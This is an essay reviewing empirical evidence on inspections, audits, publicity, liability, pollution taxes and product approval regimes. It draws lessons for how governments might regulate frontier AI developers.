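Doubling the rate of inspection at factories in the Indian state of Gujarat did not significantly reduce their average emissions, according to an earlier version of *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2014; later version 2018). Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator and chose the factories at random. According to J-PAL, a network of economists that runs field trials, 481 of 960 factories received the extra visits. Inspectors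 cited these factories for violations more than twice as often as the others. But the regulator largely reserved costly penalties for extreme polluters, and the extra visits did not uncover more factories that exceeded the limit by a factor of five or more.

When the regulator chose which factories to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. In simulations based on the trial, these visits cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA could also have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit would help most.

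Random inspections reduced harm in California but did little in Gujarat, plausibly because a citation in Gujarat rarely led to a serious penalty. In terms of Becker's formula, the inspections in Gujarat raised the chance of punishment, but the punishment for an ordinary violation stayed close to zero. No study has tested this explanation, and the two places differ in many other ways.

A government could easily inspect every frontier developer. OSHA and its state counterparts visit fewer than 1% of American workplaces in a year, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, so an AI regulator could keep staff permanently at each one. Recognising a violation would be harder. A workplace safety inspector can see that a guardrail is missing, but an AI inspector may not be able to tell whether a model is dangerous. It would also be hard to learn whether the inspections worked. The California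 study needed 818 companies to detect a 9.4% fall in injuries, which happen every day. An AI regulator would have about five developers to study and could not measure a fall in the rate of a catastrophe that has never happened.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

If inspectors lack information, a government can require companies to hire outside auditors. Gujarat has done this since 1996 for factories with high potential to pollute. The factory picks an auditor, pays the fee and can choose a more lenient one next time. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that 29% of audits under this system falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below it, where they would attract little attention. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper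 one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors had probably not taken the measurements.

The researchers changed the rules for about half of 473 factories over two years:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid a flat fee, averaging 45,000 rupees, from a central fund.
- Independent engineers repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
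- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time were more truthful where the new rules applied. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that the factories also cut emissions by 28%, mainly at the dirtiest sites, which had the most to fear from an honest report. In 2015 the regulator made random assignment compulsory across the state.

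Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another, because a factory could bribe its assigned auditor if measurements were not repeated, and auditors would still win business through a reputation for leniency if they were not randomly assigned. The old system already limited auditors to three consecutive years with one client and made false reports punishable by loss of certification, but these rules had not kept auditors honest.

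The same conflict of interest arises when an AI developer chooses and pays the people who test its models. The Gujarat remedy would be easier to apply to AI in one respect, because a second team can test an identical copy of a model, whereas a factory's emissions vary from day to day. The extra pay for accuracy also resembles the incentives that Bova and colleagues propose for private AI regulators, and other evidence from the trial suggests that it improved reporting in the second year. But the trial had 42 audit firms in its first year, all measuring standard pollutants with standard equipment, and AI has no agreed measure of danger. If only a few teams can test the most advanced models, random assignment will do little to reduce a developer's influence over them, though central payment and repeat tests would still help.

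Companies may also resist such a reform. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no law that had changed auditors' incentives so fundamentally, despite scandals in accounting and credit ratings. Three former heads of the US financial markets regulator had testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but the accounting reform of 2002 did not require it.

### Publicity as a sanction

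In 2009, OSHA began sending local newspapers and trade publications a press release about almost any inspection that led to penalties above a threshold of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. It did not announce the threshold, so companies just above it were much like those just below it, except for the publicity. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used this comparison to measure how other employers reacted to the press releases.

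After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy reports smaller effects up to 50 kilometres away, as well as fewer injuries. Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does. That figure depends heavily on the method, since a draft of the paper, Johnson (2017), gave a conservative estimate of at least 40. Even 40 inspections would cost far more than a press release.

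The improvement occurred only where trade unions were strong. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) explains that bad publicity probably gives workers more leverage and that unions help them use it. Customers can have a similar effect. Starbucks dropped a flavourings supplier a week after OSHA publicised the supplier's violations.

Publicity might also make regulators act. In a pilot in the Indian state of Maharashtra, the pollution regulator published ratings of factories from one to five stars. Early results suggested that factories with public ratings were more likely to receive a formal legal notice.

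OSHA's press releases were valuable largely because many other employers read them. A notice about one frontier developer would warn only a few rivals, who probably follow its troubles closely anyway. These companies are also constantly in the news, so another critical story might make little difference unless it contained something new, such as a failed safety test the developer had kept secret. But AI researchers are hard to replace and business customers can switch to a rival, so both have the kind of leverage that made publicity work for OSHA. They may not object, however, to a risk that falls on outsiders.

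### Oil spills and unlimited liability

In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled more than 11 million gallons of oil. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which made those responsible for a spill pay for the clean-up and for environmental and economic damage. It raised the limits on shipowners' liability and removed them for gross negligence. The Act also introduced new safety rules and phased in double-hulled tankers. According to NOAA, the US agency for oceans and weather, oil companies must also pay into a fund that covers the initial costs of responding to spills.

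*OPA 90's impact at reducing oil spills* (Homan and Steiner, 2008) compared spills from tankers and barges in US waters before and after the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, using data from 1976 to 2004. After adjusting for the amount of oil shipped, the number and size of tankers, and the price of oil, it found that the parts of the Act other than double hulls were associated with about 63% fewer spills of over 10,000 gallons. There were five such spills in 2004, compared with the 26 expected from the pattern before 1991.

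These figures probably overstate what liability achieved. It took effect alongside stricter inspections and emergency planning, and the statistics cannot separate their effects. Spills were already declining before the Act, and the estimate of 26 comes from a model based on only 15 years of data. The figures also include no comparison with waters where the law had not changed. The safest conclusion is that a package of liability and regulation coincided with a large improvement.

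A year after the Act, Oil & Gas Journal's *U.S. Oil Spill Law to Cause Growing Tanker Problem* described shipowners around the world who were trying to shield themselves from the new liability. Industry officials warned that some of their methods could cause more spills. An AI developer could similarly try to limit its liability by placing its riskiest model in a subsidiary with few assets.

The Act did not prevent the largest marine oil spill in American history, which began in April 2010 when an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 people. Federal law at the time made offshore operators pay the full cost of the clean-up but capped their liability for economic and environmental damage at $75 million, unless they had been grossly negligent or had broken safety rules. BP waived the cap. It later agreed to pay $4 billion to settle criminal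 charges and $20.8 billion to settle civil claims by federal, state and local governments. By 2018 it put the total cost at about $65 billion. Johnson cites research showing that BP's sales and margins also fell significantly in the weeks after the spill.

BP survived the Deepwater Horizon spill because it was one of the richest companies in the world and could sell tens of billions of dollars' worth of assets. A small operator could not have paid the damages from the same accident, and even the richest AI developers could not pay for one that cost trillions.

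The civil penalty also had a clear basis, the number of barrels spilled. The law set a maximum of $4,300 per barrel for gross negligence, and a court found that 3.19 million barrels had entered the sea, so the limit was about $13.7 billion. BP settled the penalty for $5.5 billion. AI accidents have no common unit like the barrel, so a court would have to assess each kind of damage separately.

### The nuclear industry's shared liability

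The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 covers nuclear accidents that would cost more than one company could pay. Each power station must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's large reactors must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, which brings the total available to roughly $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that total, and Congress has to decide who pays the rest.

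The scheme has hardly been tested. Insurers paid about $71 million after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, but the owners have never had to contribute to the shared layer, so nobody knows whether they would pay promptly for another company's disaster. Nuclear plants are also strictly regulated, and major accidents would be rare in any case, so the absence of large claims is not evidence that the scheme makes reactors safer.

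After the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear plant operators began to monitor one another through an institute that inspects its members' plants and compares their performance. Their shared payments for accidents may not have been the main reason, because they also feared that another accident would turn the public and the regulator against the whole industry.

Five AI developers could create a fund of the same size by promising $3.2 billion each, which the richest could afford. The fund would compensate the victims of a serious but limited accident, but it would cover only 0.16% of a $10 trillion loss.

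### Whether large corporate fines deter

Reviews of the research find that enforcement matters, but they find weaker evidence for fines on their own. According to a 2011 review by Gray and Shimshack, quoted by Johnson, strict monitoring and enforcement is the main reason many facilities comply with environmental law. A study by Shimshack and Ward, also cited by Johnson, found that inspections by the US environmental agency reduced violations across a whole state if they led to a fine, but had no detectable effect on other companies if they did not. A wider review of corporate crime by Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues in 2016 found mixed results for single measures such as punishment, and stronger results for combinations. Most such studies cover frequent violations at many companies, so they provide little evidence about a rare decision by a very large one.

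Even a very large fine can fail to prevent further misconduct, as the case of the Swiss bank UBS shows. In December 2012, UBS agreed to pay about $1.5 billion to American, British and Swiss authorities because its traders had manipulated benchmark interest rates. The US Justice Department agreed not to prosecute the parent bank for the manipulation if it committed no further crimes. In May 2015 the department announced that UBS had broken the agreement, partly through deceptive currency trading practices after signing it. The bank pleaded guilty over the original manipulation and paid a further criminal penalty of $203 million.

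The UBS case shows that a penalty of this size does not reliably control what every department of a large company does. The shareholders bore the cost of the fine, while the traders earned bonuses from their deals. A single case cannot show that large fines fail in general, because nobody can count the offences that the first fine prevented at UBS or at other banks.

The criminal penalty for breaking the agreement was also much smaller than the first settlement. Prosecutors are often reluctant to ruin a major bank because innocent employees, customers and the wider economy would suffer. A government might similarly hesitate to cripple an AI developer that its armed forces and public services relied on, or that it considered essential to staying ahead of China. If the developer expected this, the maximum legal fine would deter it less than the amount suggests, however much money it had.

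## What taxes on pollution and automation changed

A tax authority only has to measure the activity it taxes, whereas prosecutors had to prove that UBS had broken a rule before they could punish it. The table lists three charges or limits on air pollution, a tax on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and a cut to a subsidy for robots.

| Measure | What it applied to | Rate or price | How officials measured it |
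|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden's carbon tax, 1991 | Carbon in fuel | About $30 per tonne of carbon dioxide at first | Fuel sales |
| Sweden's nitrogen oxide charge, 1992 | Emissions from large boilers and turbines | 40 kronor (about $7) per kilogram | Continuous monitoring at each plant |
| US sulphur dioxide permits, 1995 | Emissions from power stations | Mostly $100–200 per ton until 2004 | Continuous monitoring in chimneys |
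| US tax on ozone-depleting chemicals, 1990 | Each pound sold, weighted by the damage it does | $1.37 per pound for the commonest types at first | Producers' and importers' sales records |
| South Korea's credit cut, 2018 | Spending on automation equipment | Two percentage points less credit | Companies' tax returns |

### Sweden's carbon tax

Burning a litre of petrol releases about 2.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide in any car, so Sweden could tax the fuel without measuring each car's emissions. The tax initially added about 7 cents to the price of a litre. A year earlier, Sweden had also extended value-added tax (VAT) to petrol and diesel.

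Andersson (2019), in *Carbon Taxes and CO2 Emissions*, estimated what Swedish transport would have emitted without the two taxes, using a "synthetic Sweden" made from a weighted mix of other rich countries that resembled Sweden before 1990. Once the taxes were in force, Swedish transport emissions were almost 11% lower than this estimate. An earlier version, Andersson (2015), in *Cars, carbon taxes and CO2 emissions*, estimated an average difference of 2.5 million tonnes a year between 1990 and 2005. The result held up in tests that assigned the taxes to a different start date or a different country.

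Andersson attributes 6.3% to the carbon tax alone, compared with 4.9% in the 2015 version. Yu (2024) repeated the analysis without one comparison country that may have had a similar tax, and got a best estimate of 7.7%. Petrol sales responded three times as strongly to the carbon tax as to ordinary price changes, perhaps because drivers expected the tax to last.

These studies measured emissions rather than the cost to drivers, but the tax limits that cost to $30 per tonne, because any driver who would lose more by avoiding the emissions can pay the tax instead. A fixed limit on emissions sets no maximum cost.

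Other countries have had similar results. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and Khanna (2024), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations*, combined 80 evaluations of 21 carbon-pricing schemes and found that at least 17 of the schemes had quickly and substantially reduced emissions. The reductions ranged from 5% to 21%, or from 4% to 15% after correcting for journals' tendency to publish striking results. More than 70 schemes now exist, and those the review left out may have done worse. The review also does not cover the recent sharp rise in carbon prices, according to *Carbon pricing works*, a press release from PIK, the climate institute in Potsdam.

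### A charge that Sweden pays back

Nitrogen oxides contribute to acid rain and lung disease. The OECD points out that a government cannot simply tax the fuel, because the amount a plant emits depends on how it burns that fuel. Sweden instead required large plants to monitor their emissions continuously, set a high charge on those emissions, and returned the money to the plants in proportion to the energy each produced.

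Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner (2010), in *Innovation effects of the Swedish NOx charge*, set out how this works. If a plant emits e and produces q units of energy, and all the plants together emit E and produce Q, its net payment is

t × (e − E × q/Q),

where t is the charge per kilogram. Suppose the average plant emits 300 kilograms per gigawatt-hour (GWh) of energy. A plant that produces 100 GWh and emits 200 kilograms for each pays 800,000 kronor and gets back 1.2 million. A plant of the same size that emits 400 kilograms per GWh pays 1.6 million and also gets back 1.2 million. The industry as a whole loses almost nothing, because the regulator keeps less than 1% for administration, but each plant still saves nearly 40 kronor for every kilogram it avoids.

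The refund made a high charge politically possible in Sweden. France introduced a charge on the same pollutants in 1990, but concern about competitiveness kept it at about 1% of the Swedish rate. France also did not require continuous monitoring, and its charge had no measured effect.

In Sweden, the share of plants that had taken measures to reduce nitrogen oxide emissions rose from 7% in 1992 to 62% in 1993. Emissions per unit of energy fell by 40% in the first three years and by half between 1992 and 2007. Sterner and Turnheim, in *Innovation and diffusion of environmental technology*, found that the best companies cut their emissions per unit of energy by about 70%. But total emissions from plants in the scheme hardly changed, because the scheme was extended to smaller plants and energy production rose by 77%. Plants receive the refund for each unit of energy they produce, so it encourages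 cleaner production but not lower production.

No similar group of Swedish plants was exempt from the charge, so these figures only compare plants before and after it. The plants also had individual legal limits on emissions, which began in 1988. But the 73 plants that Sweden's environmental agency examined emitted 40% less on average than their limits allowed, so the limits alone cannot explain the improvement. In a survey of 114 plants, 47% of the measures would not have happened without the charge. Another 22% were mainly responses to the limits, and the rest were taken for other reasons, such as saving money.

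Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner report a total cost of 25–40 kronor for each kilogram of nitrogen oxides avoided. Reducing emissions accounted for about half of this, monitoring for 20% and the regulator's administration for 1%. Another 23% was the estimated harm from other pollutants, such as carbon monoxide and ammonia, which increased when plants cut nitrogen oxides. A charge on one measurable danger from AI could similarly lead developers to neglect another.

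About a third of the early reductions cost little or nothing, because engineers used continuous readings to find better settings for their boilers. Chemical and food plants were less attentive. They would have minimised their costs by emitting about 100 kilograms per GWh, but they averaged 235 in 1996, possibly because producing energy was not their main business.

Some plants probably also held down production to avoid the charge. The charge initially covered plants producing at least 50 GWh a year. When Sweden lowered the threshold to 40 GWh in 1996, 16 plants producing between 50 and 70 GWh appeared in the scheme for the first time. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner suspect that several had deliberately stayed just below the old threshold. The effect was small, since these plants emitted 2.5% of the nitrogen oxides from large plants in the scheme. The threshold is now 25 GWh, according to the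 IEA, an intergovernmental energy agency.

A refund would work less well with only a few AI developers. When a plant cuts its emissions, it also reduces the total refund, and so loses part of its own. Its real saving per kilogram is

t × (1 − q/Q).

No Swedish owner ever produced more than 12% of the energy, so the refund weakened the incentive by at most 12%. A similar refund would weaken the incentive by 20% for each of five equally large AI developers, and by half for a developer with half the market. The refund also gives companies a reason to keep improvements secret, because a plant that helps its rivals become cleaner reduces its own refund. For AI, this could discourage companies from sharing safety methods. The government would need a unit of useful output as uncontroversial as a gigawatt-hour, and counting tokens would give medical advice and spam equal weight.

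### Permits for sulphur dioxide

In 1990, the United States passed a law capping power stations' total emissions of sulphur dioxide, the main cause of acid rain. The government issued permits, mostly for free, that each allowed one ton of emissions. Companies could sell permits they did not need or save them for later. The scheme began in 1995 with 110 of the dirtiest power stations and expanded in 2000 to nearly all large ones that burned fossil fuels. The final cap of 8.95 million tons a year was about half the 1980 level.

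A company without enough permits had to pay $2,000 per excess ton, adjusted for inflation, and give up permits from the following year to make up the difference. Monitors were almost certain to detect violations, and the fine was at least ten times the usual price of a permit. This easily satisfied Becker's condition for deterrence, and nearly every company complied.

Power stations emitted 36% less sulphur dioxide in 2004 than in 1990, although they generated 25% more electricity from coal. There was no uncapped group to compare them with, and emissions would have fallen somewhat without the cap, because cheaper rail transport had made low-sulphur coal from Wyoming more competitive. Estimates of how much emissions trading saved range from 15% to 90% of the cost of less flexible rules.

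The cap set the total reduction, and companies used the permit price to decide whether to cut emissions or buy permits. A power station that could easily switch to cleaner coal would cut its emissions and sell its spare permits to one that would otherwise have needed expensive equipment. Stricter rules for particular states and plants later pushed emissions far below the cap. By 2012, permits were almost worthless, and their price no longer affected companies' decisions.

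Permit trading works best when it doesn't matter much who emits each ton. This was only roughly true of sulphur dioxide, since a ton does more harm upwind of a large city. The problem could be much worse with AI. If a government capped the total compute for training and let developers trade their shares, the richest developer could buy enough to train one enormous model, which could increase the danger even though the total stayed under the cap.

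### The tax on ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and to clean electronics, destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. The United States began taxing CFCs in 1990, at a rate that depended on how much damage each chemical did. The rate for the most common CFCs was the full $1.37 per pound, more than their price before the tax. The rate for CFC-113, which does about 80% as much damage, was $1.10. By 1995 the full rate had risen to $5.35.

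The tax on CFCs was easy to administer because few companies made or imported the chemicals. It also covered many imported products that contained CFCs or had been made with them, so an American electronics company could not avoid the tax simply by moving its factory abroad and shipping the products home.

The tax worked alongside a quantity limit. Rich countries agreed to restrict production under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, and later amendments brought forward a ban on making new CFCs, with a few exceptions, to 1996. A limit makes a product scarce and raises its price, which would have given a windfall to the companies allowed to produce it. The tax transferred some of that windfall to the government.

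In the first years, American companies used fewer CFCs than the treaty allowed, which suggests that the tax sped up the move away from them. But the companies also knew that tighter limits were coming and were already developing substitutes, and no comparison group can separate the effect of the tax from these other causes. The cost of the tax is equally hard to isolate, since the companies would soon have had to replace the chemicals anyway.

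The limit on CFCs, by contrast, clearly ended legal production, since a tax would have let anyone willing to pay it continue. Neither measure could be perfectly enforced, and in the mid-1990s smugglers sold illegal CFCs to Americans with old car air conditioners.

### South Korea's "robot tax"

In 2018 South Korea cut the tax credit it gave companies for spending on automation equipment, including robots and the systems that control them. The credit fell from 5% to 3% of that spending for medium-sized companies and from 3% to 1% for large ones, while small companies kept their 7%. A medium-sized company that bought a $100,000 robot therefore received $3,000 instead of $5,000. The press called this the first robot tax, although South Korea never taxed robots.

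*Essays on the real Effects of Taxation* (Braun, 2026) includes a study, conducted with four colleagues, of what happened after Korea reduced the credit for some companies. Annual robot installations in Korean industries fell by about 30% relative to the same industries in Japan. A second statistical method also pointed to a fall, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out chance. Within Korea, installations fell more in industries where more companies had lost part of the credit. Companies that lost part of the credit also reduced their investment by about 3% of their total assets compared with similar companies that kept it in full. This is a large fall, because the average company in the study invested about 6% of its assets a year.

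The effect seems too large for a change that raised the cost of a robot by only about 2%. A new government introduced the cut as part of a wider programme that also reduced other tax breaks for large companies, including those for research and safety equipment. Braun also suggests that the reform changed what companies expected from future policy. The study leaves out companies with very high profits, whose corporate tax rate rose in the same year, but it cannot fully separate the effect of the smaller credit from that of the rest of the programme. *Robots on Sale* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2024) supports the direction of the effect, finding that companies eligible for a Japanese credit on productive equipment adopted more robots.

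The Korean cut had little effect on jobs overall. *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax* (Holtmann, Braun and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, states in its summary that affected companies employed more people, but in the 2026 version the average effect is too small to distinguish from zero. Employment rose by about 4% at older and larger companies, which could more easily raise money, but their total wage bill did not rise significantly, so the new jobs were probably low-paid. Braun cites a separate study by Kang, Lee and Quach that found a 3.8% rise in employment and lower earnings per worker at companies of a certain size.

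Companies with easy access to financing kept their total investment steady, and their sales and profits improved. Braun takes this as a sign that the old credit had encouraged them to buy robots that were not worth the cost. Younger and smaller affected companies cut investment by about 5% of their assets and did not hire more people.

This partly supports the objection that taxes on AI would slow development, since even a small change in tax treatment may have reduced investment considerably. It also suggests that such taxes would mainly burden companies short of money, rather than the richest developers, which worry regulators most. But some of the lost investment may have had little value. The study provides no evidence about safety, because the Korean government was trying to make taxes fairer and did not vary the credit by how dangerous a robot was.

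### What carries over to AI

Frontier AI, like the successful cases, has few large sources. Sweden collected its nitrogen oxide charge from about 400 plants, and there are far fewer frontier developers. Some of the developers' inputs, such as electricity and water, are also easy to measure, although Faivre and Cen note that it is much harder to tell how much of a data centre's consumption is for AI.

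However, compute is a poorer measure of danger than fuel is of carbon dioxide. A litre of petrol produces the same amount of carbon dioxide no matter who burns it, but two models trained with the same compute may differ greatly in how dangerous they are, depending on their abilities and safeguards. If Sweden had taxed fuel instead of nitrogen oxide emissions, plants would have had a reason to burn less fuel but not to burn it more cleanly. Similarly, a tax on compute would not reward a developer for making a model safer. Sweden avoided this problem by metering emissions, but nobody can meter catastrophic risk from AI.

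The pollution taxes were also easier to correct. Scientists had a rough idea of the harm from each extra tonne, and that harm changed little from one tonne to the next. Sweden kept its nitrogen oxide charge at 40 kronor for more than a decade. If that was too low, it allowed some extra pollution each year until the rate rose. Carbon dioxide and CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades or longer, but a year of undertaxed emissions still adds only a small part of the total damage. A single release of a dangerous AI model could do most of its harm before a government had time to change the rate.

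The Swedish taxes are therefore good precedents for taxing AI's electricity and water use. Weitzman's comparison of prices and quantities implies that harms that rise sharply beyond some level call for a limit rather than a tax, and dangerous capabilities fit that description. A tax could still help, as the American policy on CFCs shows. If a government restricted the most powerful models, permission to sell one might become extremely valuable, and a tax could recover part of that windfall. It could also encourage developers to move to safer designs before a stricter limit took effect.

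## Drug approval, nuclear safety and data protection rules

A limit on dangerous AI capabilities would require officials to judge a model before its developer could release it. Governments already make such judgments about medicines and nuclear reactors, and the European Union restricts what companies may do with personal data. Critics of all three systems argue that the rules do the public more harm than good. Testing that claim requires counting both the harm that the rules prevented and the products that they delayed or stopped. The prevented harm is usually harder to count because there are no records of accidents that did not happen.

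### New medicines after thalidomide

Thalidomide was a sedative that European doctors prescribed from the late 1950s, partly for morning sickness. It caused severe deformities in more than 10,000 babies. The United States largely escaped because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence of safety. Companies already had to show that a new drug was safe. In 1962 Congress also required them to prove that it worked, gave the FDA control over clinical trials, and removed the 180-day limit on the agency's decisions.

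Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical compounds a year as drugs between 1951 and 1962, but only 16.1 a year between 1963 and 1970. To estimate how many they would have introduced without the 1962 law, Peltzman fitted an equation to the years 1948–1962, using the number of prescriptions, spending on doctors and the stock of existing drugs. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, which would make the law responsible for the whole decline. Peltzman estimated that patients lost far more from missing effective drugs than they saved by not buying useless ones, with a net cost equivalent to a 5–10% tax on all drug purchases.

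The equation relies on only 15 years of data and leaves out scientific opportunity, so it could not account for the easiest discoveries running out. Britain, which did not adopt the American law, provides a rough check. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. If the United States had kept its earlier lead, it would have had about 2.2 times as many new drugs as it did, whereas Peltzman's equation implies about 2.9 times. Both figures imply a large loss, and Peltzman replies that the British comparison understates it, because British companies also dropped drugs that could not recover the cost of American approval.

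The value of those missing drugs is less certain. Peltzman inferred it from what patients bought, but purchases may not reflect a drug's value if advertising misled doctors, as Congress thought when it acted. He therefore repeated the calculation with experts' ratings of the drugs and reached the same conclusion. Policy experts gave such estimates an "exceedingly chilly reception", according to a 1977 essay in the magazine *Regulation*, now in the archive of the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours less regulation. A later Cato Institute article puts the cost of developing a drug in 1976 at $24 million, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s.

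Peltzman's article does not assess drug safety, so its tax of 5–10% leaves out any deaths and injuries that the law prevented. Thalidomide is poor evidence for the 1962 changes, because the FDA kept it off the market under the old law. The Cato Institute (2024) also quotes two drug researchers who believe that the new requirements would not have stopped it. Delay protected Americans, because births in Europe revealed the danger while Kelsey was asking questions. This supports giving an AI regulator the power to hold back a release, but it is also a reason not to rely on the tests. The case also fits Gans's argument about learning through use, since Americans learned from harm to people elsewhere. If a developer releases a model everywhere on the same day, no country can learn from the others in this way.

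Some of the delay in approving drugs came from a shortage of FDA staff to read the applications, not from the standard of evidence. Since 1992 drug companies have paid user fees that fund reviewers, and in return the FDA aims to meet deadlines. Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access to drugs under this system saved the equivalent of up to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons led to the loss of at most 56,000. In the same year, however, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. A government could fund extra reviewers without setting strict deadlines.

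In *Peltzman Revisited*, the economist Casey Mulligan studies two later changes to drug regulation. In 2017 Congress renewed the user fees for generic drugs, cheaper copies of existing medicines, and lowered the barriers to making them. More manufacturers entered the market and prices fell. Cheaper copies reduce the reward for inventing new drugs, but Mulligan finds that the gain to consumers outweighed this effect. Mulligan also estimates that faster approval of vaccines in 2020 brought unprecedented net benefits. Those vaccines still went through trials with tens of thousands of volunteers, so their success supports speeding up review but not abolishing it.

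### Looser rules for medical devices

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes. Class III devices, the riskiest, generally need clinical evidence, and approval costs a company $75 million on average. A Class II device usually only has to be similar to one already on sale. Clearance costs $24 million and delays the launch by ten months. For most Class I devices, the company only has to register its factory. The cost figures come from a survey of 204 mostly young companies.

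Over the years, the FDA has moved some types of medical device to a lower regulatory class. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) compares them with similar types that stayed in the same class.

| Change | Innovation | New companies per year | Reported deaths and serious injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class III to II, such as soft contact lenses | Patents and new devices rose by at least 140% | Rose by 600%, from one every ten years per device type | No significant change |
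| Class II to I, such as ventilator tubing | Patents rose by 62%, but the preferred comparison could not rule out chance | Rose by 72% | Fell significantly |

The price of outpatient procedures that used the deregulated Class I devices also fell, by 32%. This is good evidence that approval costs can suppress useful products. Most of the extra innovation came from smaller companies with little experience with the FDA.

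Rogers attributes the fall in injuries to greater exposure to lawsuits. In the 1990s, a manufacturer of a Class II device could often defend itself in court by pointing out that the FDA had cleared it. Once a device moved to Class I, that defence disappeared and carelessness became more expensive. Consistent with this explanation, Rogers finds that safety improved most at large companies, which are less able than small ones to escape a big judgment through bankruptcy. A later round of deregulation, after the defence had already disappeared, had no detectable effect on safety. Shavell's theory of judgment-proof companies predicts both results.

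But the FDA had picked device types that had good safety records and had been on sale for years. Rogers expects early deregulation to be riskier, because engineers are still discovering how a new product can fail. Frontier AI models are at that early stage. The study therefore supports relaxing the rules for a kind of model after long experience with it, while keeping review for the most capable ones.

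It also suggests that approval should not protect a developer from lawsuits. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that full FDA approval of a Class III medical device blocks many claims under state law. If approval of an AI model had the same effect, the developer would lose its financial reason to fix any danger that the regulator missed.

### Why nuclear plants became expensive

Most products become cheaper as manufacturers gain experience, but American nuclear plants became more expensive. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) reports that, across 107 plants, the cost per unit of capacity more than doubled each time total US nuclear capacity doubled. In three of the four main reactor designs, the first plant was the cheapest. Plants begun after 1970 cost an average of 241% more than planned.

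Nuclear plant costs were rising before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, though many people blame the safety rules that followed it. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs* cites an official report that costs rose by 15–20% between March 1967 and March 1968. More expensive labour and materials added about 6%, and much of the rest came from higher interest rates, longer schedules and stricter interpretation of safety requirements. Some of these pressures also affected coal and oil plants.

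According to Eash-Gates and colleagues, indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings accounted for 72% of the increase between 1976 and 1987. A government cost database from 1988 suggests that safety rules contributed to these costs. New requirements arrived while plants were under construction, so engineers changed the designs and crews redid finished work. Managers were preoccupied with inspections, and morale was low.

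Eash-Gates and colleagues studied why the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete shell around a reactor, became more expensive between 1976 and 2017. They attribute about 30% of the increase to safety staff and procedures that slowed work on the site, and roughly another 30% to research and redesign, which had several aims, including safety. Most of the rest came from productivity falling for other reasons. In one survey, construction workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because of management problems such as missing tools and crews getting in each other's way.

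Safety rules also influenced the redesigns and perhaps morale, so the 30% is closer to a minimum than to their full effect. It is also unclear how far the figure applies to the rest of a plant, because direct spending on the containment building was only 3–4% of total cost in 1976 and 1987.

Some other countries have controlled nuclear costs better than the United States. French costs fell when the same company built several plants of one model, and Japanese costs were stable between 1980 and 2011, partly because national policy was supportive. China, Japan and South Korea have built reactors faster than the world average since 1990, although few outsiders have verified their costs. France had safety rules too, so regulation alone cannot explain the American record. Standard designs and stable requirements seem to matter a great deal, but recent French and Finnish projects have had serious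 delays and cost overruns.

A nuclear reactor can take ten years to build, so rules often change during construction and can force builders to redo finished work. An AI regulator could avoid some of this disruption by applying new requirements only to models whose training has not yet begun. Developers train models in months, so a new rule could start with the next model.

The rules also had benefits. About half of the reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, but the containment building kept in almost all the radioactive material. The Soviet reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 had no such building. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at 21.5 trillion yen, nearly $200 billion. Preventing one accident of that size would offset large construction costs.

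When nuclear electricity was unavailable, people mostly used electricity from coal or gas. In 2007 Markandya and Wilkinson estimated in *The Lancet* that air pollution from European power stations killed about 24.5 people for each terawatt-hour of electricity generated from coal, 2.8 for gas and 0.05 for nuclear power. A large reactor produces around 8 terawatt-hours a year. By these estimates, if a safety rule stops one such reactor and a coal plant replaces it, about 200 people a year die. If a gas plant replaces it, about 22 do.

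Nobody knows how many American reactors the safety rules stopped, because electricity demand also grew more slowly than expected and interest rates were high. But a regulator that counts only nuclear accidents, and ignores the harm from whatever replaces nuclear power, will set the rules too strictly. An AI regulator should also ask what people would use instead. Holding back a system that diagnoses cancer does much more harm if the alternative is no diagnosis than if last year's system is nearly as good.

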